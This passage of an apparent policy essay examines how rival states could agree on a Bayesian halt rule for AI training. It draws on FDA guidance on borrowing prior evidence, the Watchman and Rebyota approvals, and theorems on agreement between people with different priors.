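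The FDA asks companies that use an informative prior to calculate the probability of their claim from the prior alone. This probability should be lower than the threshold for success. Otherwise a favorable prior could hide poor trial results, and the company might win approval despite them.

A halt rule with a single threshold can't pass this test in both directions. With a threshold of 10%, Green's enthusiastic prior would trigger a halt before the trial begins, while Blue's skeptical prior would allow training to continue. This matters less in medicine, where an unproven device stays off the market. Blue and Green could avoid the problem by setting separate thresholds for halting and clearing a model, such as the 15% and 5% in the earlier example, and starting from a prior between them.

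The FDA also suggests a way to express the strength of a prior as a number of patients. It calls this the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = n × V1 / V2

Here n is the number of patients in the new trial, V1 is the variance of the estimate without borrowing, and V2 is the variance with it. Subtracting n from the ESS gives the number of patients borrowed. If a trial has 200 patients and borrowing cuts the variance from 0.10 to 0.08, the ESS is 250, so the company has in effect borrowed 50 patients.

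When a prior is worth more participants than the new trial has, the FDA warns that the prior may be too informative and may need to be weaker. Blue's and Green's priors, each worth about 320 volunteers, would both have triggered this warning in the 2025 trial, but could avoid it in a trial of 600 people. A state that wanted to keep a strong prior could therefore offer to pay for a larger trial. Its rival would have some reason to accept, because the new data would count for more.

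The agency sets no fixed limit on borrowing and decides case by case. If it thinks a prior is too strong, the company can give the old data less weight or cap the number of patients whose data it borrows. The company can also enroll more people or accept a higher probability threshold.

### Choosing the studies

The January 2026 draft has much more detail on how to select evidence. The FDA wants companies to set their criteria for including studies before they start searching. They should then review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug may not work, and describe the sources they rejected as well as those they used.

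An earlier study is more relevant to a new trial if it is recent, had similar patients, treatments and outcomes, and measured those outcomes in the same way. The FDA generally prefers randomized comparisons, because borrowing from them requires fewer assumptions. It also prefers data on individual patients to published averages, which make it hard to adjust for differences between the earlier patients and the new ones.

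These standards would help Blue and Green less than they help the FDA, because both states already know what the main studies found. A rule that admitted only trials in working laboratories would exclude the computer study that favors Green. The laboratory trial that favors Blue would be excluded if the rule admitted only studies of models from the past year. Both rules sound reasonable, but each state could tell in advance which one favored it.

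As a remedy, the FDA's draft says it can help to settle the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials to be borrowed from. It is too late to do this for the 2025 trial. But Blue and Green could agree how much the next trial will count in the one after it before the next trial's results are known, when neither would know which side the agreement would help.

### A hypothetical trial with 600 volunteers

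The FDA expects most companies to give borrowed data less weight than new data, and the draft explains why with an example from pediatrics. If a drug has succeeded in adults and the company borrows those results at full weight for a trial in children, the adult data alone would often meet the usual standard for success, so the children's results would hardly matter. A more reasonable prior would be centered on the benefit in adults but wider.

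The simplest way to give old evidence less weight is a power prior. Statisticians raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which sets how much each old patient counts compared with a new one. A power of 1 counts them equally, and a power of 0 ignores the old data. With normal distributions, this multiplies the precision of the old result by that power.

In a hypothetical trial, Blue and Green recruit 600 volunteers to test a new model on the same three core tasks as in 2025. Fifteen of the 300 people without AI succeed, compared with 33 of the 300 with it, a risk ratio of 2.2. The danger level is 2, the probability threshold is 50%, and the states use only the 2025 trial as prior information.

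On the log scale, the new result is 0.79, and its variance is:

0.89 / 33 + 0.95 / 15 = 0.090

This gives a precision of 11.1. The 2025 result was −0.24, with a precision of 2.7. If the states count the old trial at full weight, the combined estimate is:

(11.1 × 0.79 + 2.7 × −0.24) / 13.8 = 0.59, a risk ratio of 1.80

| Weight on the 2025 trial | Volunteers borrowed | Probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 | Verdict |
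|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62% | Halt |
| 0.25 | 36 | 55% | Halt |
| 0.50 | 73 | 48% | Continue |
| 1 | 146 | 35% | Continue |

The verdict changes at a weight of about 0.42. Yet the FDA's warning about strong priors would not apply to any row, since even at full weight the states borrow fewer than 150 volunteers for a trial of 600. The new result is so close to the danger level that a little old evidence can change the verdict. A limit on the strength of a prior keeps it from overriding a clear result, but it can't stop a weak prior from changing the verdict when the result is close.

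Borrowing also changes how often the rule makes each kind of mistake. At full weight, a halt would require a risk ratio of about 2.5 in the new trial, instead of 2. If the new model is harmless, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from about 3% to under 1%. But if the model triples novices' success, the chance of missing the danger rises from roughly 8% to 25%. Kert Viele, a statistician at a consulting firm that designs Bayesian trials, describes the same trade-off for drug development in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (2026). He writes that strong borrowing brings large benefits when the old and new trials agree closely and large risks when they don't, while weaker borrowing brings smaller benefits over a wider range of differences.

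Nobody has a formula for the right weight. The FDA suggests that it may help to formally elicit experts' judgments of how much to borrow. The experts would then judge the relevance of the 2025 trial instead of the risk ratio itself. That may be easier, though in this example their answer would still decide the verdict.

Viele's firm has also used what it calls a tipping-point analysis, which finds the amount of borrowing at which a result changes. Here the tipping point is a weight of 0.42. Blue and Green would only need to agree on whether the weight should be above or below 0.42, as with the cutoff that Carlin's method gives for priors. But after the trial, each would know which answer it wanted, so they would do better to fix the weight beforehand and publish the tipping point afterward to show how close the decision was.

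### Discounts that adapt to the new data

A power prior with a preset weight is a fixed discount, so it doesn't depend on what the new trial finds. Adaptive discounts reduce borrowing as the old and new results diverge. They are meant to protect against prior-data conflict, which occurs when the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. The FDA wants companies to simulate such conflicts before the trial, including the case where the treatment has no effect.

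A mixture prior, one of the simpler adaptive methods, combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one and gives each a starting weight. Suppose Blue and Green give a weight of 50% to the 2025 result and 50% to a vague prior centered on no uplift, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The vague prior fits the new risk ratio of 2.2 somewhat better, so the weight on the 2025 result falls to 40%. It would have fallen to 17% if the new ratio had been 4, and risen to 59% if it had been 1.

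With the actual result, the probability of danger is 46.5%, just below the threshold for a halt. The result would be a halt if the states gave the 2025 trial a starting weight below about 29%. Even with an adaptive method, the states therefore still have to agree on the starting weight and the width of the vague prior.

Bayesian hierarchical models treat the true effects in several trials as draws from one common distribution and estimate how widely those effects vary. If the effects are similar, each trial borrows a lot from the others. This works best with many trials, but Blue and Green would have only two. The 2010 guidance warns that two studies provide little information about the variation between them, so the prior for that variation may have to be fairly precise.

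In the hypothetical case, the states would in effect have to choose the variation between trials themselves. The verdict changes when the standard deviation between trials is about 0.50 on the log scale, so the true risk ratios in two trials would typically differ by a factor of about two. If the states expect larger differences, they borrow less from 2025 and halt; otherwise they continue.

Other methods measure how similar the old and new data are and use a formula to convert that similarity into a weight for the old data. Elastic priors work this way, and the FDA notes that their flexibility can make any particular formula hard to justify. Viele warns that, under some formulas, a trial can fail even though slightly worse results would have succeeded, because the worse results would have agreed better with the old data and borrowed more from it.

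The crudest version is to test whether the trials differ significantly, then ignore the old trial if they do and count it fully if they don't. For the hypothetical trial, the test gives a p-value of 0.13, so the states would count the 2025 trial fully and continue training. But the 2025 trial was so small that the test could easily miss a real difference.

According to Viele, device reviewers often prefer fixed discounts, while the drug guidance encourages adaptive methods. He sees some justification for this, because devices tend to change in small steps, so old and new data are less likely to conflict. By that reasoning, an adaptive discount is the better fit for AI models. However, a fixed discount would be easier for two governments that distrust each other to check, since it takes only simple arithmetic.

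### When everyone expects the new model to be better

Discounting an old result reduces its influence but doesn't correct it. Hierarchical models assume that trials are exchangeable, which roughly means nobody has a reason to expect a higher result in one than another. Under the practical test in the 2010 guidance, clinicians who compare the planned trial with the earlier ones should not be able to predict which way the results will differ.

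The 2025 trial would probably fail this test, because newer models give better advice. The device guidance allows statisticians to adjust for known differences and then treat what remains as exchangeable. The 2026 draft similarly lets companies add a bias term, which shifts the old result by an assumed amount, if they have reason to suspect a bias or reliable evidence of its size.

In the hypothetical case, the shift would not have to be very large. If the states agreed that newer models multiply the 2025 risk ratio by more than about 1.7, they would halt even with the old trial at full weight. That factor would raise the old estimate from 0.79 to 1.35, close to the pooled estimate for a typical task in that trial. However, Green could propose a factor of 2 and Blue 1.2, and neither would have data from novices to support its choice.

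### Is the drug guidance final?

The FDA (2026) asked for comments on its draft drug guidance by March 13. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the advice could still change. The device guidance has been final since 2010.

Most commenters supported the draft but wanted changes. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) includes many of their replies. Two American trade groups, PhRMA for drugmakers and BIO for biotechnology companies, objected that the draft seemed to treat Bayesian methods as a tool mainly for children's medicine and rare diseases. BIO also thought the documentation demands could discourage companies from using these methods. PhRMA had the same worry about priors that contain almost no outside information, since there is little in them to justify.

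The American Academy of Pediatrics was more concerned about borrowing too freely. It pointed out that results from adults may be a good guide to teenagers but a poor one to small children. It also asked the FDA to make clear that old data should be judged by whether they still fit current practice, not by a fixed age limit. The same principle would suit AI trials, but Blue and Green would have more to argue about than under a simple cutoff date.

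Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, warned that some companies can't share their full datasets or algorithms because of legal restrictions or other firms' rights. It asked when the FDA would insist on seeing them. It also noted that it can be hard to determine how much to down-weight borrowed evidence, and wanted the final guidance to address this instead of leaving it to individual reviews.

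Viele finds the draft vague about how a company and the FDA should agree on a prior. Experts differ, so two companies with similar evidence could face different demands. Reviewers also change jobs, and companies need to know that a new reviewer won't reopen an agreed prior without relevant new data. A halt agreement would need the same protection, since it might have to last through several changes of government.

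Borrowing also has less precedent than the attention to it suggests. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) points out that most successful Bayesian submissions so far have kept to conventional limits on false positives. Two well-known cancer trials used priors with little or no outside information, and their Bayesian part was the method for deciding when to stop or how to assign patients.

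### Other regulators

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is still at an earlier stage. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) mostly lists questions, such as how much weight a prior should carry and which error rates could replace the usual one when a trial borrows data. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028. One proposed topic is the use of the same prior information in several analyses, which could lead to the double counting that Blue and Green would have to watch for.

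The concept paper followed EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), a meeting of regulators, companies and researchers. There, the statistician Annette Kopp-Schneider explained that borrowing adds no power if regulators insist on the same false-positive rate whatever the truth is. A company gains from borrowing only if the regulator accepts that the old and new data are probably similar. In its 2026 draft, the FDA goes further and advises against using the rise in false positives to measure how much a trial borrows, because that calculation assumes the drug has no effect, while the borrowed data suggest that it works.

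Participants at the workshop also discussed a case in which the FDA accepted a Bayesian result and the EMA did not. The two agencies are on good terms and have no military secrets to keep from each other, so Blue and Green are unlikely to agree more reliably just by reading the same guidance.

International rules on borrowed evidence are sparse. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, has allowed Bayesian methods since 1998 if the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. It has since addressed borrowing evidence from adults for children, and in 2025 it published a draft on trials that change their design as data come in. PhRMA wants the FDA to work through the council on a common guideline for Bayesian trials.

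China has moved faster than Europe. Its drug regulator published guidance on Bayesian borrowing shortly after the FDA's draft, according to Duke-Margolis. Clinical Trials Arena's *The Bayesian challenge complexity that pays off* reports that China and Japan already permit Bayesian methods. American and Chinese officials therefore both have colleagues who have thought about how to discount old data. These colleagues would be useful in technical talks on a halt rule, though their experience is with drugs, not AI.

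### The missing referee

The FDA's rules work because a company needs the agency's permission to sell its product. A company that thinks the agency's discount is too harsh still has to accept it, improve its evidence or give up. The FDA can ask for the data and code, rerun the analysis and refuse an application it finds unconvincing. No regulator has this power over Blue and Green. Neither needs the other's permission to train a model, and neither could make the other hand over secret results.

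A drug application has only one reviewer to satisfy, the FDA, which also simplifies the statistics. Frank Harrell, who advises the agency's drug center, argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that the rate of wrong positive verdicts is acceptable by definition when the analysis uses the reviewer's own prior. A halt rule would have to satisfy two reviewers with different priors.

A company also has good reason to settle with the FDA on a prior, because it can't sell its product until they agree. Delay suits Blue, however, because training continues while it and Green have no working halt rule. Blue could spend years negotiating over the weight of each old study.

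## What happened when borrowed evidence was disputed in medical approvals?

Two FDA approvals show how a regulator that can block a product handles such disputes. The evidence for the Watchman, a heart implant, came partly from a trial that used a fixed discount on older data. Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from returning, relied on a trial with an adaptive discount. The FDA approved both products even though each trial missed a target set in advance.

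### Borrowing from a trial with known flaws

The Watchman is a device for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool and clot in a small pouch of the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes an ischemic stroke. Patients usually take warfarin, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding, including in the brain (a hemorrhagic stroke). The Watchman plugs the pouch, and most patients can then stop warfarin.

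The first large trial, PROTECT AF, randomly assigned 707 patients to the device or warfarin in a ratio of about two to one. The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *WATCHMAN LEFT ATRIAL APPENDAGE (LAA) CLOSURE TECHNOLOGY*, reports a final rate of 2.2 strokes, clots elsewhere in the body or cardiovascular deaths per 100 patient-years with the device, compared with 3.7 with warfarin. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) The device's advantage came from fewer hemorrhagic strokes and deaths, while ischemic strokes were slightly more common with it.

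An advisory panel had backed the device by 7 votes to 5 in 2009, according to MD+DI's *How Will 3rd FDA Panel View Boston Scientific's Watchman Heart Device* (2014). But the PROTECT AF trial had important weaknesses, so in 2010 the FDA told the company to run another trial. That trial, PREVAIL, randomized 407 patients. Its analysis also borrowed data from PROTECT AF patients who would have met PREVAIL's entry criteria, and gave those data half weight.

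PREVAIL had two main tests of effectiveness. Each required a posterior probability of at least 97.5% that the device was "noninferior", meaning not worse than warfarin by more than a set margin. This is the same as requiring the upper end of the 95% credible interval to fall below the margin. The first test covered strokes, clots elsewhere and cardiovascular or unexplained deaths over 18 months. The second covered only ischemic strokes and clots elsewhere after the first week, and the device could pass it on either the ratio or the difference between the event rates for the device and warfarin.

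| Test | Margin | January 2013 | June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: rate ratio | 1.75 | 1.07 (0.57 to 1.89), missed | 1.21 (0.69 to 2.05), missed |
| Second: rate ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 (0.5 to 4.2), missed | 2.8 (0.9 to 7.3), missed |
| Second: difference in percentage points | 2.75 | 0.53 (−1.90 to 2.73), met | 1.63 (−0.23 to 3.42), missed |

In January 2013 the device missed the first test, with a posterior probability of 95.7%, and passed the second by 0.02 percentage points.

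The device also passed a safety test, which required the upper limit for the rate of early complications to be below 2.67%. The result was 2.652%. For this test, PREVAIL borrowed data from earlier studies at full weight. Only six of its own 269 device patients had such a complication, but a rough calculation from those patients alone puts the upper limit at about 4%, so the device would have failed without the borrowed data.

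### The strokes that came after the analysis

The plan called for the final analysis once every patient had been in the trial for six months. By then only 28% had reached their 18-month visit, so a statistical model had to estimate much of the 18-month rate. The old data also had more influence than "half weight" suggests. PREVAIL had collected 396 patient-years of its own data and borrowed 619 from PROTECT AF, about 61% of the total. The FDA's 2010 guidance warns about priors that outweigh the new trial, and by this measure PREVAIL's did.

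A second panel met in December 2013. The FDA asked its members to consider "the totality of data", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approving First-of-its-Kind AFib Device*. They voted three times, 13 to 1 each time, that the device was safe, that it was effective and that its benefits outweighed its risks (Boston Scientific, 2013). The lone dissenter, quoted on a blog of the medical journal NEJM, objected that endpoint data from 28% of the patients were not enough to judge noninferiority.

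Within months, new data seemed to support the dissenter's caution. In February 2014 the FDA received longer follow-up from PREVAIL that showed more ischemic strokes among patients with the device. The agency said this "raises new questions about the effectiveness of the device", as MD+DI reported, and called a third panel. By June the posterior probability on the first test had fallen to 92.6%, and the device had failed both versions of the second test.

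The device looked worse in PREVAIL's own patients than in the combined analysis. Fourteen patients with the device had an ischemic stroke or a clot elsewhere, compared with one on warfarin. The device group was larger, but its rate was still about seven times as high. If the true rates were equal, a split this unfavorable to the device would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. On the broader first test, 24 of 269 device patients and 9 of 138 warfarin patients had an event. With a flat prior, these counts give roughly a 74% probability that the device was within the margin, so borrowing raised the probability considerably, but not enough for the device to pass.

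It is harder to say whether borrowing hid a real danger or corrected for bad luck. PREVAIL's warfarin group had one event in 298 patient-years, a very low rate for people on warfarin. The rate in PROTECT AF was about three times as high, and at that rate a group like PREVAIL's would have one event or none about one time in six. The borrowed data reduced the ratio of the device's event rate to warfarin's from about 7 to 2.8. In Boston Scientific's summary of CHAMPION-AF, a later trial of a successor device, the rates were 1.1% a year with the device and 0.7% with newer blood thinners, a ratio of about 1.6. The device and the drugs were different, but this suggests that the combined estimate was closer to the truth than PREVAIL's alone.

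Critics had stronger grounds for questioning the old trial itself, PROTECT AF. The nonprofit NCHR pointed out to an FDA panel that the trial's warfarin group had more hemorrhagic strokes than patients in other warfarin studies. If that happened by chance, the prior exaggerated the device's benefit, and a 50% discount would only have halved the weight of the error.

### Approval after a split vote

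The third panel, in October 2014, agreed unanimously that the device was safe. It split 6 to 6 on effectiveness, and the chair, Richard Page, broke the tie by voting no (NEJM's *FDA Panel Gives Cautious Endorsement to Novel Boston Scientific Device* (2014)). It then voted 6 to 5, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. Boston Scientific's announcement, *FDA Advisory Committee Panel Votes In Favor Of The WATCHMAN™ Left Atrial* (2014), led with the favorable vote.

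One member, Rick Lange, said, "If something is not noninferior then it's inferior." The failed tests showed only that the trial could not rule out a result worse than the margin, but Lange then reasonably asked how the panel could recommend an inferior treatment. Page answered that the "totality of data argues in favor of clinical choice". Members wanted the FDA to restrict the device to a narrow group, such as people who could take warfarin but didn't want to. Neither trial had studied those patients separately.

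The FDA approved the Watchman on March 13, 2015. Its panels only give advice, although the agency usually follows them (Healio, 2013). The legal standard was a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA's summary bases this on PROTECT AF, PREVAIL and two registries of patients who received the device outside the randomized trials. PREVAIL's failed tests were part of that evidence but did not prevent approval. The FDA limited the approved use to patients who could take warfarin but had a good reason to want a non-drug treatment.

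FDA approval did not oblige Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, to pay for the device. Boston Scientific's *Formal Request for a Medicare National Coverage Determination (NCD)* (2015) argued that "the totality of data" supported the device. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applied its own test of whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary". In November 2015, its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* proposed paying for the device only within approved studies, and only for patients who could not safely take warfarin. The FDA's labeling excluded exactly those patients. The proposal was still open to comment, but it shows how widely two agencies of one government could differ over the same trials.

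The memo also quotes an assessment by the insurance association Blue Cross Blue Shield, which found the evidence insufficient. The assessment criticized PROTECT AF's patient selection and losses to follow-up, and noted that PREVAIL had used that trial as its prior. The company's agreement to discount the older data gave the insurers no reason to trust them.

### Rebyota and the two thresholds

Rebyota is a suspension of gut bacteria from donated stool, given as an enema to prevent repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhea. Its developer, Rebiotix, originally planned two phase 3 trials (large trials meant to support approval) of about 300 patients each. In 2013 the FDA relaxed its permit requirement for fecal transplants, which Rebiotix said made it hard to recruit patients. According to an FDA briefing document (2022), the company therefore proposed a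 single phase 3 trial that would borrow evidence from its smaller phase 2 trial.

The FDA accepted two thresholds for the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. A probability above 99.93% would count as the equivalent of two successful trials, and a probability above 97.5% as the equivalent of one. The exact figures, 0.9993275 and 0.9750338, allow for two planned early looks at the data. Rebiotix had adjusted both slightly at the end of the trial to reflect how much data it had at each look, but this did not change the outcome. The posterior probability was 99.1%, so Rebyota met the looser threshold but not the stricter one.

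The table compares the FDA's result with rough calculations that use a flat prior and the same patient counts.

| Data used | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Probability that Rebyota is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 alone | 64% | 44% | about 97% |
| Phase 3 alone | 71% | 62% | about 92% |
| FDA's result, phase 3 with borrowing | 71% | 57% | 99.1% |
| Both trials at equal weight | 70% | 56% | about 99.4% |

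Neither trial alone would have passed the looser threshold of 97.5%. The two together would not have passed the stricter threshold even with the phase 2 patients at full weight, so a dispute over the discount could have changed only the verdict under the looser one. With a fixed discount, the combined result falls below 97.5% if each phase 2 patient counts for less than about 43% of a phase 3 patient. The 99.1% result corresponds to a weight of about 80%.

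Whether the trials could be combined therefore mattered a great deal. FDA reviewers judged them "generally exchangeable" because they tested the same product in similar patients with similar designs. The trials were not identical, so the agency accepted a model that would borrow less if their results diverged. The FDA's slides for its September 2022 panel of outside advisers include exchangeability among the steps in designing a Bayesian study. But the agency asked the panel whether all the available data supported Rebyota's safety and effectiveness, not whether the model had borrowed the right amount.

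The borrowing was open to dispute. It lowered the placebo group's estimated success rate from 62% to 57% but hardly changed Rebyota's. Phase 2 patients generally needed at least two earlier recurrences to enroll, and phase 3 patients only one. Each recurrence makes another more likely, so we would expect a lower placebo success rate in phase 2. Borrowing that rate could make Rebyota look better than it was in the phase 3 population. However, the phase 3 placebo results show no consistent pattern by number of earlier recurrences, so the enrollment difference may not explain the lower phase 2 rate.

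During the review, the FDA asked Rebiotix to align the two trials' definitions of success, follow-up periods and rules for which patients to count. This raised the posterior probability from 98.6% to 99.1%. Rebiotix had also discovered that its original phase 2 data wrongly left out six patients who were randomized but never treated. It reported the analysis it had promised, with the error, and added a corrected version. Every version of the analysis led to the same conclusion on both thresholds.

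The FDA approved Rebyota in November 2022, after its review committee recommended approval. The agency had the authority to decide that the trials were similar enough, to request a different analysis, and to accept evidence equivalent to one successful trial instead of two.

### Which disputes did the rules prevent?

The advance agreements made it harder to change the test after a disappointing result. PROTECT AF had used a noninferiority margin of 2, while PREVAIL used 1.75 for its first test. In January 2013 the upper end of PREVAIL's interval was 1.89, so the device failed but would have passed under the older margin. Because the plan specified 1.75, the company could argue that the failure didn't matter much, but not that the device had passed.

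The agreements did not settle what should happen after a failure. The FDA could respond to the Watchman's failed tests by approving it for a narrower group, and to Rebyota's result by treating it as one successful trial. A halt rule allows no intermediate outcome unless the parties write one into it. If Blue and Green copied Rebyota's two thresholds, they would also have to agree what happens to training when the probability falls between the thresholds, because otherwise each would appeal to the totality of the evidence.

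PREVAIL's plan also fixed the date of the final analysis but did not specify how to treat strokes that occurred later. The FDA could reopen the question because the application was still pending. If the first analysis had been the only one and strictly binding, the Watchman would have kept its pass even though the next 17 months of data reversed the result. In a halt agreement, whichever state had won the scheduled analysis would have a reason to argue that later data should not count. Blue and Green could reduce this problem by waiting until every volunteer had finished, or by scheduling a second analysis and agreeing that it would replace the first.

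## Will rival states agree once they have seen the same data?

Blue and Green can commit to a verdict by agreeing on a schedule of analyses, but a government that doesn't believe the result will look for a way out of the commitment. Economists and statisticians have proved several theorems about when people who see the same evidence should come to agree. Most of these theorems are less encouraging than they sound because of what they assume.

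### What a shared prior would do

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on indefinitely. The theorem holds even if each person has private information.

To prove this, suppose Blue and Green share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Blue's probability of danger is 60% and Green's is 40%. Blue's probability must then be 60% for every version of its secret information consistent with the common knowledge. Someone with the same prior who knew only the common knowledge would average over those versions and also get 60%. The same reasoning about Green's secret information gives 40%. But one prior and one body of common knowledge can produce only one probability, so Blue's and Green's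 probabilities cannot differ.

In Aumann's example, two people each privately toss the same coin of unknown bias once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising their figures until they match.

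This would be very useful to states with secrets. Suppose Blue and Green share a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Green then receives intelligence that raises its probability to 60%, and Blue learns something that lowers its own to 11%. From these figures alone, Blue can calculate that Green's information multiplied the odds by 6, and Green can calculate that Blue's information halved them. If the two pieces of information are independent, both states arrive at 43% without revealing a source.

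If Blue doesn't know Green's prior, it can't do this calculation. Green's 60% might reflect alarming intelligence, or Green might have believed 60% all along and learned nothing. But the priors don't have to be equal. If Blue knew that Green had started at 40%, it could calculate that Green's information had multiplied the odds by 2.25, and apply that factor to its own prior. The two states would still disagree, but only because their priors differ. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* similarly disputes the claim that "anything can happen" once theorists stop assuming a common prior.

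### Is it reasonable to have different priors?

Aumann took the assumption of equal priors from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* defends a similar view. On this view, Blue's 10% and Green's 40% are posteriors that the two states reached from a common prior through different histories. They could agree if they exchanged everything they had learned, but that would include decades of classified research and the habits of mind of whole scientific communities.

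Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own preferences but not that they have their own probabilities. Blue and Green would probably make the same distinction. Each can accept the other's judgment of how much a halt would hurt it, because a country is the best judge of its own interests. But each thinks the other can be wrong about what AI does.

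Morris also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against assuming common priors. If people had common priors, they could never disagree in public, yet apparently rational people do so all the time, so the assumption must be missing something important. Lederman replies, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, that the theorem also requires the two people to have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that both update it by Bayes' theorem. Without this knowledge, they can disagree even if they share a prior and both update it correctly.

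Both arguments are hard to apply to Blue and Green, who have no common prior and could not verify one if they had it. Aumann says that posteriors become common knowledge when people announce them "and trust each other", but Blue and Green do not trust each other.

### When opinions merge

Even if the states can't start from the same prior, enough data might make the difference unimportant. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who watch the same endless stream of data will eventually make nearly the same predictions, if neither rules out what the other thinks possible. This condition is called absolute continuity (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes people who meet it as "not too opinionated".

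Blue and Green meet the condition in the original example, where a model is either harmless or doubles novices' 10% success rate. If 32 of 160 volunteers succeed with AI, the odds that the model is dangerous rise about 1,200-fold. Blue's probability of danger rises from 10% to 99.3% and Green's from 40% to 99.9%, so both reach the same verdict under any reasonable threshold.

Green's odds of danger are six times Blue's before and after this trial, because the data multiply both by the same factor. The percentages converge only because both are close to 100%. With less data, the percentages can move apart, as when seven successes among 40 volunteers widened the gap between Blue and Green from 30 percentage points to 41.

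If Blue's prior that the model is dangerous were exactly zero, Blue would be sure that the data would eventually persuade Green, since Green accepts that the model might be harmless. Green would see a 40% chance that the model is dangerous and that Blue would never be persuaded of it. A treaty could easily exclude priors of zero when there are only two possible truths. The condition is much more demanding for beliefs about endless streams of data, and *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning need "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs".

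### The same data, read differently

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions of future data. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) points out that people can agree on those predictions and still disagree about what the data mean. Blue and Green might both expect 20% of volunteers to succeed in the next laboratory trial. If Blue thinks that the results of volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory are weak evidence of what terrorists could do in a garage, repeating the trial will not settle the disagreement.

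Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny doubt of this kind can prevent agreement forever. In a version of their example, Blue's prior for danger is 1/3 and Green's is 2/3. They watch an endless series of safety tests that each end in "warning" or "clear". Blue is almost certain that a dangerous model would produce warnings 70% of the time and a harmless one 30%. Green is almost certain that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each allows for a very narrow range around its figures and a very small chance that the tests mean nothing.

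If the share of warnings settles at 70%, Blue concludes that the model is dangerous. Green expected 72%, and after so many tests it can't attribute the difference to chance, so it decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to its prior of 2/3. If the share settles at 72%, Green concludes that the model is dangerous and Blue returns to its prior of 1/3. At 50%, both return to their priors. Wherever the share settles, their final probabilities differ by about a third or more. Each state expects this disagreement from the start, because it is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and that its rival won't.

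The example is contrived, since few officials would dismiss a test over two percentage points. In the general result, agreement is fragile if people think large surprises are unlikely but not extremely unlikely, and it survives if they think the probability of a surprise falls with its size as fast as it does under a normal distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when the doubts are small, the two sides' beliefs stay close for long periods before they drift apart. A halt agreement would last only a finite time, so that drift shouldn't worry Blue and Green much.

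They have more reason to worry about how a prior affects trust in the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an economist who expects a small effect and therefore tends to distrust a study that finds a large one. More evidence can also have less effect. If inspectors find radioactive residue at one site, that is strong evidence of a secret nuclear weapons program, and residue at three sites would look like proof. But if they find it everywhere in the country, they should suspect their instruments. Similarly, if 39 of 40 novices completed a procedure that only 10% can normally complete, Blue might reasonably question the trial before it questioned the model.

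### If the trial might be rigged

Blue may also suspect that Green rigged the result. Suppose Green runs a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If Green ran the trial honestly, a positive result is 16 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one (80% ÷ 5%), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 16.

Now suppose that Blue sees a probability r that Green rigged the trial to come out positive whatever the truth is. The factor becomes:

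(r + (1 − r) × 0.80) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.05)

If r is 20%, this is 0.84 / 0.24, or 3.5.

| Suspicion that the trial was rigged | Factor for a positive result | Posterior from a prior of 10% | Posterior from a prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 64% | 91% |
| 1% | 13.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 5% | 8.3 | 48% | 85% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 28% | 70% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 16% | 53% |

Trust in the data can matter more than the prior. A skeptic with a prior of 10% who trusts the trial completely ends with a posterior of 64%, while someone with a prior of 40% who thinks the trial is equally likely to be rigged or honest ends with 53%. With a threshold of 50%, Blue would halt only if it thought the chance of rigging was below about 4%.

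A bigger trial would hardly help. Even if it never missed a danger or raised a false alarm, a 20% suspicion of rigging would limit the factor to 5, because a harmless model would still produce a positive result one time in five. That would raise Blue's estimate of the danger from 10% to only 36%. Blue and Green would therefore do better to spend money on making the trial harder to rig than on recruiting more volunteers.

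The result also changes what Blue thinks of Green. With a prior of 10% and a suspicion of 20%, Blue expects a positive result 30% of the time and expects rigging to be the cause in two thirds of those cases, so a positive result would raise its suspicion from 20% to 67%. Someone with the same suspicion but a prior of 40% would raise it only to 42%. Blue could be honest and logical and still end the trial more convinced of Green's bad faith than of the danger.

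### Who should run the trial?

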